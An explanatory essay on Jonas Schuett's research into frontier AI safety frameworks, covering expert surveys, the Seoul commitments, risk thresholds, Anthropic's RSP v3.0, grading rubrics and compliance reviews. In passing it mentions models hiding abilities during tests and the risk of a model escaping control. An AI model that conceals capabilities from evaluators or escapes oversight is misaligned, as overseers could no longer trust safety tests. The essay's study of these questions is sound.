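# Jonas Schuett on frontier AI safety frameworks and responsible scaling policies

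## Who Schuett is, and how safety frameworks developed from 2023 to the Seoul commitments

Jonas Schuett is a lawyer who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) companies manage the risk that their systems contribute to a catastrophe. He leads the Risk Management Team at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, and holds a law degree from Heidelberg University and a doctorate in law from Goethe University Frankfurt. Before joining GovAI, he advised the UK Cabinet Office on AI and was a policy intern at Google DeepMind, according to an older profile on the OECD's AI site, *Jonas Schuett*. He now publishes under the name on his current GovAI staff page, *Jonas Freund*, but his papers from 2023 to 2025 appeared under Schuett. According to that page, he "regularly advises frontier AI companies and governments", though the companies are not named. This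 work gives him a view of company practice that most academics lack, but it also means that he may be advising companies whose policies he judges. He also writes a free weekly newsletter, which had reached 35 issues by May 2026. In its directory entry, Reletter's *AI Risk Management Newsletter*, he describes his job as helping companies to manage risk better and helping governments to codify what the companies do. His published research has much the same aim, and he has written nearly all of it with co-authors.

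### What a safety framework contains

The research centres on safety frameworks, which are companies' policies for keeping catastrophic risks from their frontier AI at an acceptable level. Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. The risks are mainly attacks with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over an AI system. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) set the threshold for "catastrophic" at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, which they concede is somewhat arbitrary. They give no figure for "acceptable" and observe that there was no universal standard, so each developer set its own.

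They divide a typical framework into risk identification, risk assessment, risk mitigation and risk governance. To see how these fit together, suppose a company is about to train a model called Heron.

The company's specialists begin with risk identification, asking how Heron could lead to a catastrophe. They settle on one route, in which a person with undergraduate biology training uses the model to produce a known pathogen. From this they derive a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Heron will cross it if it can give such a person substantially more help than a search engine and a textbook can. The company could instead have written a risk threshold, which states directly how much risk is too much, such as a one-in-100,000 yearly chance that Heron enables a deadly outbreak. Alaga and colleagues mention that frameworks could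 adopt quantitative thresholds of this kind, but the frameworks they describe are mostly based on capabilities.

Next the company has to find out what Heron can do. Its staff give volunteers a set of laboratory planning tasks. Half the volunteers use Heron and half use the internet alone, and the staff decide in advance what score will count as crossing the threshold. If the cut-off is 25% of tasks correct and the volunteers with Heron reach 30%, Heron has crossed the threshold by that measure. But a high score on a planning test doesn't show that someone could make a working pathogen, and Alaga and colleagues describe efforts to connect test results to real-world abilities as "nascent".

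The score triggers the safeguards that the company chose beforehand. The company adds filters that block dangerous biology requests, and it tightens security around Heron's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run Heron without any filters. If the filters are easy to evade, the company reaches what Alaga and colleagues call a red line, and it must stop until it works out how to make the system safe. A promise to stop developing or deploying a model until the required safeguards are in place is called a pause commitment.

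Risk governance is meant to ensure that all this happens. Someone has to own the decision on Heron, someone else has to check it, and outsiders need to be told the results. Otherwise, a product team with a launch date could repeat the test with different volunteers until the score came out at 24%.

### The 2023 survey

In the spring of 2023, no company had published a policy of this kind. Between 26 April and 8 May, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asking what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. They defined AGI as AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as "AGI labs". Of the 92 people they invited, 51 (55.4%) responded. Respondents rated up to 50 statements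 about what labs should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

On average, 85.2% of respondents supported each practice and 4.6% opposed it. Seven practices had 98% support, including risk assessment before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, and third-party model audits. The only practice without majority support was for labs to notify each other before deploying powerful models, which about 42% supported.

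One statement in the survey, that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, anticipated later pause commitments. It received a mean score of 1.6. Lab employees rated it lower (1.4) than other respondents did (1.9), although the difference was not statistically significant. Schuett and colleagues noted that much remained open, including what exactly a lab should do once it finds a dangerous capability and whether several labs could pause together. The survey included most elements of a safety framework, but no rule obliging a company to take a given step in response to a given test result.

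The percentages should be discounted somewhat as evidence of what experts think. Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at AGI labs, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society (people could name more than one sector). Lab employees also gave the highest scores, with a mean of 1.54 compared with 1.16 among academics. Schuett and colleagues had based some of the statements on practices that labs already followed or had announced, so lab employees were partly endorsing their own employers' plans. The team acknowledged that it had probably favoured people it knew, and that future surveys should include specialists in safety engineering and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It also suspected that abstract wording had increased agreement, which it called "a feature, not a bug", since broad support could give later work on the details a foundation. That is reasonable, and the survey is good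 evidence that a small professional community, labs included, had no objection in principle to these practices. But the team did not ask respondents whether the practices work, or what a company would give up to follow them.

Schuett and colleagues described a simple model of how a practice becomes law: companies experiment with different mechanisms, best practices emerge, standard-setting bodies adopt them, and the standards then pass into legislation. They said the survey was meant to help with the second step, though they expected the steps to overlap in practice.

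### From Anthropic's policy to the Seoul summit

The company experiments followed within months. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the concept of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund describe the original policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 commentary. Anthropic defined a series of capability levels and matched each with the safeguards it would require, known as AI Safety Levels. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, a commitment it dropped in version 3.0 in February 2026. It also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and update the policy regularly.

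The British government took up the idea almost at once. It was preparing to host the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies beforehand. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October (UK government, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*). The government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) alongside them, listing nine processes that such policies might include. The first was "responsible capability scaling", which resembled Anthropic's policy in both name and substance. A company following it would assess risks before developing or deploying a model, specify risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each threshold, and prepare to pause if those safeguards were missing. It would also share details with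 governments and other companies, and let outsiders verify its conduct. The government required none of this, and said in its announcement that the field had no established best practices yet. It thanked GovAI, among other organisations, for contributing to the list.

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Alaga and colleagues read it as having its own red line, under which OpenAI must apply safeguards that bring the risk back down to "Medium" if a deployed model's capabilities rate above that level. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

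The practice spread well beyond these three in the same month. On 21 May, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, as well as the large American developers. Thirteen of the 16 had no framework at the time. All 16 committed to publishing one, focused on severe risks, before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

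*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA has archived in full, combines firm promises with a good deal of discretion.

| Subject | What signatories promised | What they could decide themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | To set out when severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, with reasons and examples | Where that point lies, and whether to define it by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting of deployment |
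| Stopping | Not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | Whether the safeguards are sufficient |
| Outside involvement | To explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing risks | Whether to involve them in that work |
| Openness | To report publicly on how they carry out the commitments | What to withhold because publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit |
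| Changes | To give public updates, with reasons, when their approach changes | When to change it, and how |

The promise to stop is the strongest in the text, but its force depends on the thresholds. A company could keep its word by setting thresholds so high that no model it plans to build would come near them. The commitments require that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and they call for input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate", but they name no body to carry out that check and attach no penalty to a breach. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director and one of Schuett's co-authors on the 2023 survey, still called them a "historic step forward" in the British press release. He expected them to speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. In the same release, the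 computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them.

Most signatories published a framework. The start-up Magic, which was not among the original 16, published the fourth in July 2024, and METR counted twelve by March 2025. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) gives the same number for May, and METR still listed twelve in December 2025. Ten of these came from original signatories and the other two from Magic and NVIDIA. The other six original signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, were still not on the list more than nine months after the deadline.

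The total depends somewhat on the source. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, refers to "more than a dozen" firms in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. The dozen frameworks METR counted differ considerably. METR found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight, and it noted that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular domains rather than catastrophic risk alone. Some variation was to be expected because the Seoul text left companies so much discretion.

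### From emerging practice to foundation for law

Over the same period, Schuett and his co-authors grew more confident in how they described frameworks. In September 2024 he, Alaga and Anderljung wrote that frameworks had "only recently emerged" and that scholarship on them was scarce. They also wrote that many of the methods in frameworks were so new that best practices for assessing and mitigating the risks did not yet exist. Eight months later Homewood and colleagues, with Schuett as the last of 14 authors, wrote that frameworks "have emerged as a best practice". By 2026 Williams and Freund were calling them a foundation for regulation, naming California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. In terms of the model from the 2023 survey, the practice had moved from company experiment to legislation in about two and a half years.

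When Homewood and colleagues call frameworks "best practice", they are describing how widely frameworks are accepted more than how well they work. They cite, among others, METR, which had promoted the idea from the start, and the Frontier Model Forum, whose members write the frameworks. They also say that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its own framework, and without that knowledge nobody can show that following one reduces risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review that Bengio leads, describes frameworks more cautiously as a "prominent" approach to managing risk. It says they differ in how they define their thresholds, how often they call for evaluations and how comprehensive their safeguards are. Williams and Freund do not expect current frameworks to remain fit for purpose as AI capabilities and risks increase.

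## Whether the frameworks keep risk at an acceptable level

A company cannot show that its framework keeps risk acceptable unless it says how much risk it would accept. In 2024, no frontier AI company appeared to have a clear limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares these companies with older industries that do have limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

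### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI companies had capability thresholds instead, and a capability is only a proxy for risk. The harm a model adds also depends on how many people want to misuse it, what else they would need to cause harm, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues thought companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. A risk threshold accounts for both likelihood and severity. It also lets a company hold biological and cyber risks to the same standard, because the company can express both in expected deaths or economic damage. Setting the limit before seeing the estimate also prevents a company from choosing a limit that makes the estimate acceptable.

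The main difficulty is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers poorly understand how AI systems work and why they fail. The relevant information is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack. A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies split a risk into steps and ask separate assessors about each one. Someone also has to weigh possible deaths against scientific and economic benefits. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice for this, and point out that companies already do it implicitly whenever they release a model.

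They therefore recommend using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. A company first sets a risk threshold. It then maps how a model could cause harm and works out the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed that threshold. This level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on for decisions because testing a model's capabilities is easier than estimating its risk. Until risk estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. For example, exceeding one might oblige the company to notify its board or run deeper tests.

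Take Heron again, with invented figures. Suppose the company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a successful biological attack that would not have happened without Heron. It believes that there are 20 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of success unaided. If every attacker uses Heron, and Heron multiplies the chance of success by *m*, the added yearly risk is roughly:

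20 × 1/1,000,000 × (*m* − 1)

This comes to 1 in 10,000 when *m* is 6, so the company would set its capability threshold at a sixfold increase in success and design tests to detect one. But with 200 attempts a year, Heron would reach the limit when *m* is 1.5. With 20 attempts a year and another 20 by people who try because of Heron, it would reach the limit when *m* is 3. The company could measure Heron's abilities perfectly and still set the threshold four times too high, because it had to guess how many people would attack.

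That is a good reason not to treat the result as a strict rule. The calculation is still worth doing, because a company that picks a sixfold threshold by instinct has made the same guess about attackers without writing it down.

Capability tests have also turned out to be less dependable than Koessler and colleagues hoped. Explaining version 3.0 of its RSP, Anthropic (2026) said that some models had clearly approached its capability thresholds but that it could not tell whether they had crossed them. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, which is a sensible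 response to doubt but depends on the company being able to afford them.

### Who should set the thresholds

Uncertainty this large gives whoever chooses the inputs a lot of power. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed experts in the autumn of 2024. Of the 379 invited, 166 took part, rating up to 98 statements on the same −2 to 2 scale as the 2023 survey. Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (a mean of 1.56) and disagreed most strongly with letting companies set them alone (−1.43). They also opposed letting governments set them alone (−0.42), and preferred panels that include both, along with academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). They worried that companies might downplay risks to stay under a threshold (1.44).

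Respondents were less enthusiastic about the method that Koessler and colleagues proposed. They agreed that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (1.22), but agreed only mildly that companies should use them to set capability thresholds (0.56). On a similar statement, people from the private sector were neutral (−0.08), while others were mildly in favour (0.70). The average response on whether to avoid a strict rule, such as a ban on deploying any system above a risk threshold, was zero. Respondents supported pausing development and deployment when a model passes a capability threshold and the company can't put adequate safeguards in place (0.83).

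The survey is better evidence on who should set thresholds than on whether thresholds work. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly asked whether thresholds are an appropriate tool, and that their questions may have implied that thresholds are.

### Measuring risk against competitors

The Heron example concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. Its baseline is a world without the model. Koessler and colleagues warned that if the baseline includes competitors' future models, each company could behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

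Companies have since moved in that direction. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief with Schuett as last author, reports that thirteen organisations had safety frameworks. At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's framework at the time said that the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's framework had a similar clause, but it also required the company to confirm the facts rigorously, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

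Williams and colleagues show that this reasoning holds only if several things are true. Blocking dangerous instructions on one model may achieve little if a terrorist can already get them from another, but the company must know what its competitor's model can do and which safeguards it has, and much of that information is private. Total misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about the weaker model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Other harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people exposed. Loss of control is worse still, since a second model with a 1% chance of escaping could double the overall probability.

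Even accurate assessments can allow standards to slip. Each company might reasonably call a 5% increase in total risk small, but ten decisions in a row that each add 5% raise the total by 63%. Williams and colleagues also describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the worker's disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

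Williams and colleagues call marginal risk sensible in general, but they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline. They say this should not become best practice without much more analysis and public discussion. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly warns of a collective weakening of standards. It also notes that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development.

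### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its RSP to focus on the problem of competitors. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund describe the main changes to the RSP in the commentary that gives the fullest account of Schuett's views on a single framework.

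| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, subject to a clause about competitors | Drops the general pause commitment |
| Existing safeguards | Required for models that reach the relevant threshold | Anthropic keeps them whatever its competitors do |
| Stronger future safeguards | Commitments by Anthropic | Largely "industry-wide recommendations", which Anthropic promotes but does not promise to follow alone |
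| Reporting | System cards describing individual models | Adds a Risk Report every three to six months, with an assessment of overall risk |
| Planning | Broad standards for later capability levels, mostly undefined | Adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are not binding |

The recommendations include security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights, which earlier versions presented as Anthropic's own commitment. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if competitors had weaker ones, but now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

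Anthropic said it eased its safety restrictions because its tests were ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might find the safeguards for higher capability levels impossible to achieve. An executive put it more bluntly in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

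### How Williams and Freund judge it

Williams and Freund think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Previously, deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning. They think a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk but defends deployment won't have the same effect. They also say that some people have lost trust in Anthropic's remaining commitments, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. In their view, Anthropic's own logic implies that it should be pushing harder for regulation, and it could have made more promises of its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals,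 judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it will "effectively be grading its own homework".

They also give five reasons to be more positive. They would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a promise it won't keep. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic covers some models that it uses only internally and explains its decisions to proceed, which no other frontier AI company did in a structured way. The Roadmap has concrete near-term goals, so outsiders can judge whether Anthropic's plans are realistic. Anthropic has not lowered any existing safeguard, and it promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards where the cost is comparable. They also welcome continued experimentation because they think it is too early for the industry to settle on one approach.

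Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because of the pause commitment. They became more favourable after studying the policy closely, and came to see the Roadmap and Risk Reports as partial compensation. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they stress that the clause about competitors had always made the commitment conditional.

If the industry's best-known pause commitment was unlikely to hold, Anthropic's earlier framework offered less protection than its text implied, and version 3.0 looks better partly because the earlier framework was so weak. Williams and Freund say that whether the update makes the world safer overall depends on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies react.

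### Was dropping the pause commitment the best option?

Williams and Freund's favourable view rests largely on the argument that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pause commitment and honour it, which would mean falling behind and, in the company's view, losing its ability to do safety research. It could keep the commitment but use the clause about competitors to avoid pausing, which would give it an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and introduce other measures, which is the option they prefer.

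But Anthropic could have published Risk Reports and a Roadmap while keeping its promise, or replaced the promise with a narrower one, such as a pause until the board and an outside reviewer had approved the next step. Williams and Freund's own suggestion of board approval shows that intermediate options existed. The new policy also does not remove the incentive to play down marginal risk, because Anthropic can still rely on a comparison with competitors when it decides to proceed. If it relies on one, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in its governance, must approve the Risk Report. This is a useful check, though the company still makes the comparison itself.

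Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, answers the first of these points by arguing that staff cannot plan around achievable goals while a policy also tells them to do whatever would make risk very low. He also argues that reports written under a threat of pausing would be worse, because the company would always have a reason to conclude that its models were below the threshold. He thinks the old policy worked best when its targets were ambitious but achievable, such as making models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. In his view, pausing alone in the present political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its competitors. He does not rule out a future pause, but opposes committing to one in advance.

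This is a serious argument about incentives, and Anthropic's trouble with its biology tests partly supports it. But the person making it works for the company that benefits, and the same argument would justify dropping almost any commitment that became burdensome.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. An earlier post in the same series reports that some observers now consider safety commitments from any AI company worthless. Williams and Freund partly agree with the critics, saying that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it. Their point that it was always conditional is weaker for the first year. The 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic did not broaden the clause until October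 2024, so it was reasonable to take the original text at its word.

The three-option argument shows that openly dropping a promise is better than keeping it in bad faith, but not that Anthropic had to choose between the two or that the risk under either policy is acceptable.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer address that last question in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which they wrote in their own names for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI. They examined five frameworks that predate version 3.0 and found that none stated how much risk would remain after safeguards or set out a process for estimating it. They also argued that the frameworks relied too heavily on tests. A test shows the least a model can do, because testers may fail to draw out an ability or the model may hide it, so a low score doesn't prove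 that a model is safe. They also found that companies planned mainly for dangers they already understood. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not understand that capability well enough.

Collman and colleagues want companies to quantify risk, and so do Koessler and colleagues. They disagree about what companies should do while the estimates are unreliable. Koessler and colleagues would let companies rely mainly on capability thresholds while methods improve. Collman and colleagues suspect that an honest estimate would already show the risk to be unacceptable, and they think a company that can't account for unknown dangers has no basis for continuing. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy partly meets their demand by requiring each Risk Report to assess overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it, but it sets no level of overall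 risk at which Anthropic must stop.

### What has happened since

Anthropic has carried out at least some of the new policy, publishing its first Risk Report in February 2026. It had also amended the policy four times by July. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), an April amendment allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. This partly addresses the worry about self-reporting. In July, however, Anthropic narrowed the group that must receive fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

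Anthropic has had more trouble with the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It revised the definition in April and July, and conceded that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, the company can meet the threshold if it observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase and further acceleration seems likely. The company must therefore use considerable judgement to separate the effect of automation from that of extra staff and computing power. It would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if it estimated that progress would be far slower without advanced AI tools.

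The previous policy called for safeguards in response to a dramatic acceleration of this kind, and for a pause if they weren't ready. Anthropic now says those safeguards may be impossible for one company. The July policy calls for security research, fuller records of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour and Risk Reports with outside review. Anthropic promises to delay development only in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model and it cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The second is when every competitor that has or will soon have a comparable model can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs.

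As Karnofsky argues, a company has less reason to deny that it has crossed a threshold if it doesn't have to pause. But the new policy illustrates Williams and Freund's main concern, since crossing a threshold that could once require a pause now mostly leads to research and disclosure. The quality of the disclosure depends partly on outside review. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a significantly redacted report covers a model that crosses this threshold, but the company itself judges whether a model has crossed it.

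There is little public evidence so far that other companies have weakened their frameworks in response to version 3.0. Some had made theirs more dependent on what competitors did before it appeared. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and OpenAI added its clause about competitors that April. Google DeepMind removed that statement in September 2025 but kept similar language about security. If frameworks do get weaker, it will be hard to separate the effect of Anthropic's example from that of existing competitive pressure.

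## How outsiders should assess the frameworks

Anthropic decides for itself whether its models have crossed the thresholds in its framework. Alaga and colleagues argued in 2024 that companies should not also decide whether their frameworks are adequate. They wanted governments to eventually make that judgment, with input from academia and civil society, and wrote a grading rubric that outsiders could use immediately.

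### The grading rubric

The rubric has three categories, divided into seven criteria and 21 indicators. Effectiveness is whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, adherence is whether the company will follow it, and assurance is whether outsiders can check both.

| Category | Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility: how likely the framework is to keep risk acceptable | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
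| Effectiveness | Robustness: whether it allows for uncertainty | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility: how hard the commitments are to meet | Difficulty, competence, resources |
| Adherence | Compliance: how likely the company is to keep them | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment: whether the responsible staff are able to do the job | Access to resources, autonomy |
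| Assurance | Transparency: whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny: whether third parties examine the framework | Expert review, implementation audits |

Graders judging the credibility of Heron's framework would look for an argument connecting the laboratory planning test to the chance of an outbreak, with evidence for each step. The company would do better on robustness if it tightened its safeguards at a score of 20% rather than 25%, because that would leave a safety margin. It would do worse on empowerment if the product team could overrule the staff who run the test.

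Graders give a framework a grade from A to F on each criterion. An A means any further improvement would be marginal and the company's effort clearly matches the stakes. A C means the framework meets the core of the criterion but has notable weaknesses, and an F means almost every part needs work. Alaga and colleagues give sample grades for five hypothetical frameworks but do not grade any real company.

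"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" suggests applying the rubric through a survey, a Delphi study or an audit. A survey of independent experts, ideally more than 20, takes the least effort but leaves little room for discussion. In a Delphi study, the experts also read anonymised summaries of each other's reasons, discuss them in a workshop and can then change their grades. This takes longer, and participants may defer to the leading experts rather than follow the best argument. Auditors can read confidential documents and interview staff, which helps most in grading credibility and the three adherence criteria, but they depend on the company's cooperation.

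Alaga and colleagues admit that graders may disagree, because qualities such as robustness are hard to measure and the middle grades are hard to tell apart. Few people have the expertise to do the grading. A company can learn from a low grade what to improve, but not how. The criteria also have no weights, although some clearly matter more than others. A framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it got an A on everything else, which is partly why they advise against a single overall grade.

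### How twelve real frameworks scored

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, did produce overall scores. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, released in December 2025 and later revised, scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The researchers adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave less credit for discretionary wording than for firm commitments.

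In the revised version Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (both 18%), xAI and NVIDIA (both 16%), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its RSP, which predates the February 2026 rewrite. SaferAI discloses that it contributed to G42's framework.

The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, and the older industries had decades to reach it. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in risk governance, where the best existing practices would score 75% and the median is 20%. Companies could close much of that gap without any scientific advance. Most companies, for example, scored zero on having a dedicated executive risk officer. Setting limits on risk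 looks harder. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, the approach Koessler and colleagues had recommended in 2024.

The overall scores also show why Alaga and colleagues were wary of them. Anthropic leads mainly because it scored 49% on governance. On risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, it scored 21%, behind OpenAI (28%) and Meta (27%). Rankings also depend on what graders assess. SaferAI put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it assessed more than the frameworks' text.

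SaferAI's researchers read only published frameworks, so they could not tell whether companies follow them. They mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, even though its framework promised to share such results. Another company might manage risk well and write little about it. The researchers' scores also depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is, so a company could earn credit for a capability threshold set far too high to catch a dangerous model. They conclude that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits.

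### Compliance reviews and adequacy reviews

A compliance review checks whether a company follows its own framework, while an adequacy review checks whether the framework, and how the company carries it out, are good enough to manage the risks. A company whose thresholds are too high could pass a compliance review every year and still fail an adequacy review.

Homewood and colleagues cover only compliance reviews that companies voluntarily commission from third parties. Assessing compliance is the easier task because the reviewer doesn't have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, citing research in other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. If a company measures marginal risk against its competitors, reviews of those competitors would also give it better evidence of their safeguards.

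They break the design of a review into six questions and suggest three levels of ambition for each.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts from several fields |
| What can the reviewer see? | High-level sources such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal procedures, plus staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
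| How does the reviewer judge compliance? | Against the framework's own wording | Against a short list of specific controls | Against a detailed list of controls |
| What does the company disclose? | That a review took place | The overall result, with a private summary for key stakeholders | A public summary, with private details for key stakeholders |
| What happens if the company fails? | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It does the same for a broader set of key areas |
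| When do reviews happen? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) appear at every level because they have long experience of compliance work and of handling secrets. They know little about frontier AI, so Homewood and colleagues suggest combining them with evaluation firms such as METR, which have that expertise but had never done a compliance review. Companies can mix the levels, though some combinations make little sense, such as hiring an evaluation firm when the reviewers will only see organisation charts.

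Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage the minimalist or the more ambitious version for a first review. The minimalist version would be of little use to outsiders. They would learn that accountants had looked at some high-level documents, but not necessarily what the accountants concluded. The company would not have to delay anything if it failed the review. The minimalist version would mainly be useful as practice for a better review.

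### Turning a promise into a check

Many commitments are too vague to test as written. Homewood and colleagues' solution is to state an objective and then list controls, which are specific policies or measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. Anthropic's promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months is a good candidate. The objective might be that outsiders always have a recent assessment of the overall risk, with controls such as these:

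| Control | Implemented |
|---|---|
| Anthropic published its latest Risk Report within six months of the previous one | Yes / No |
| The report contains an assessment of overall risk | Yes / No |
| A named employee is responsible for meeting the deadline | Yes / No |

Even the deadline needs some interpretation. The August 2026 report concerned Anthropic's models as of 15 July, so the reviewer would have to decide whether the six months run from the assessment date or the publication date. Once that is decided, two reviewers with the same documents should reach the same answer.

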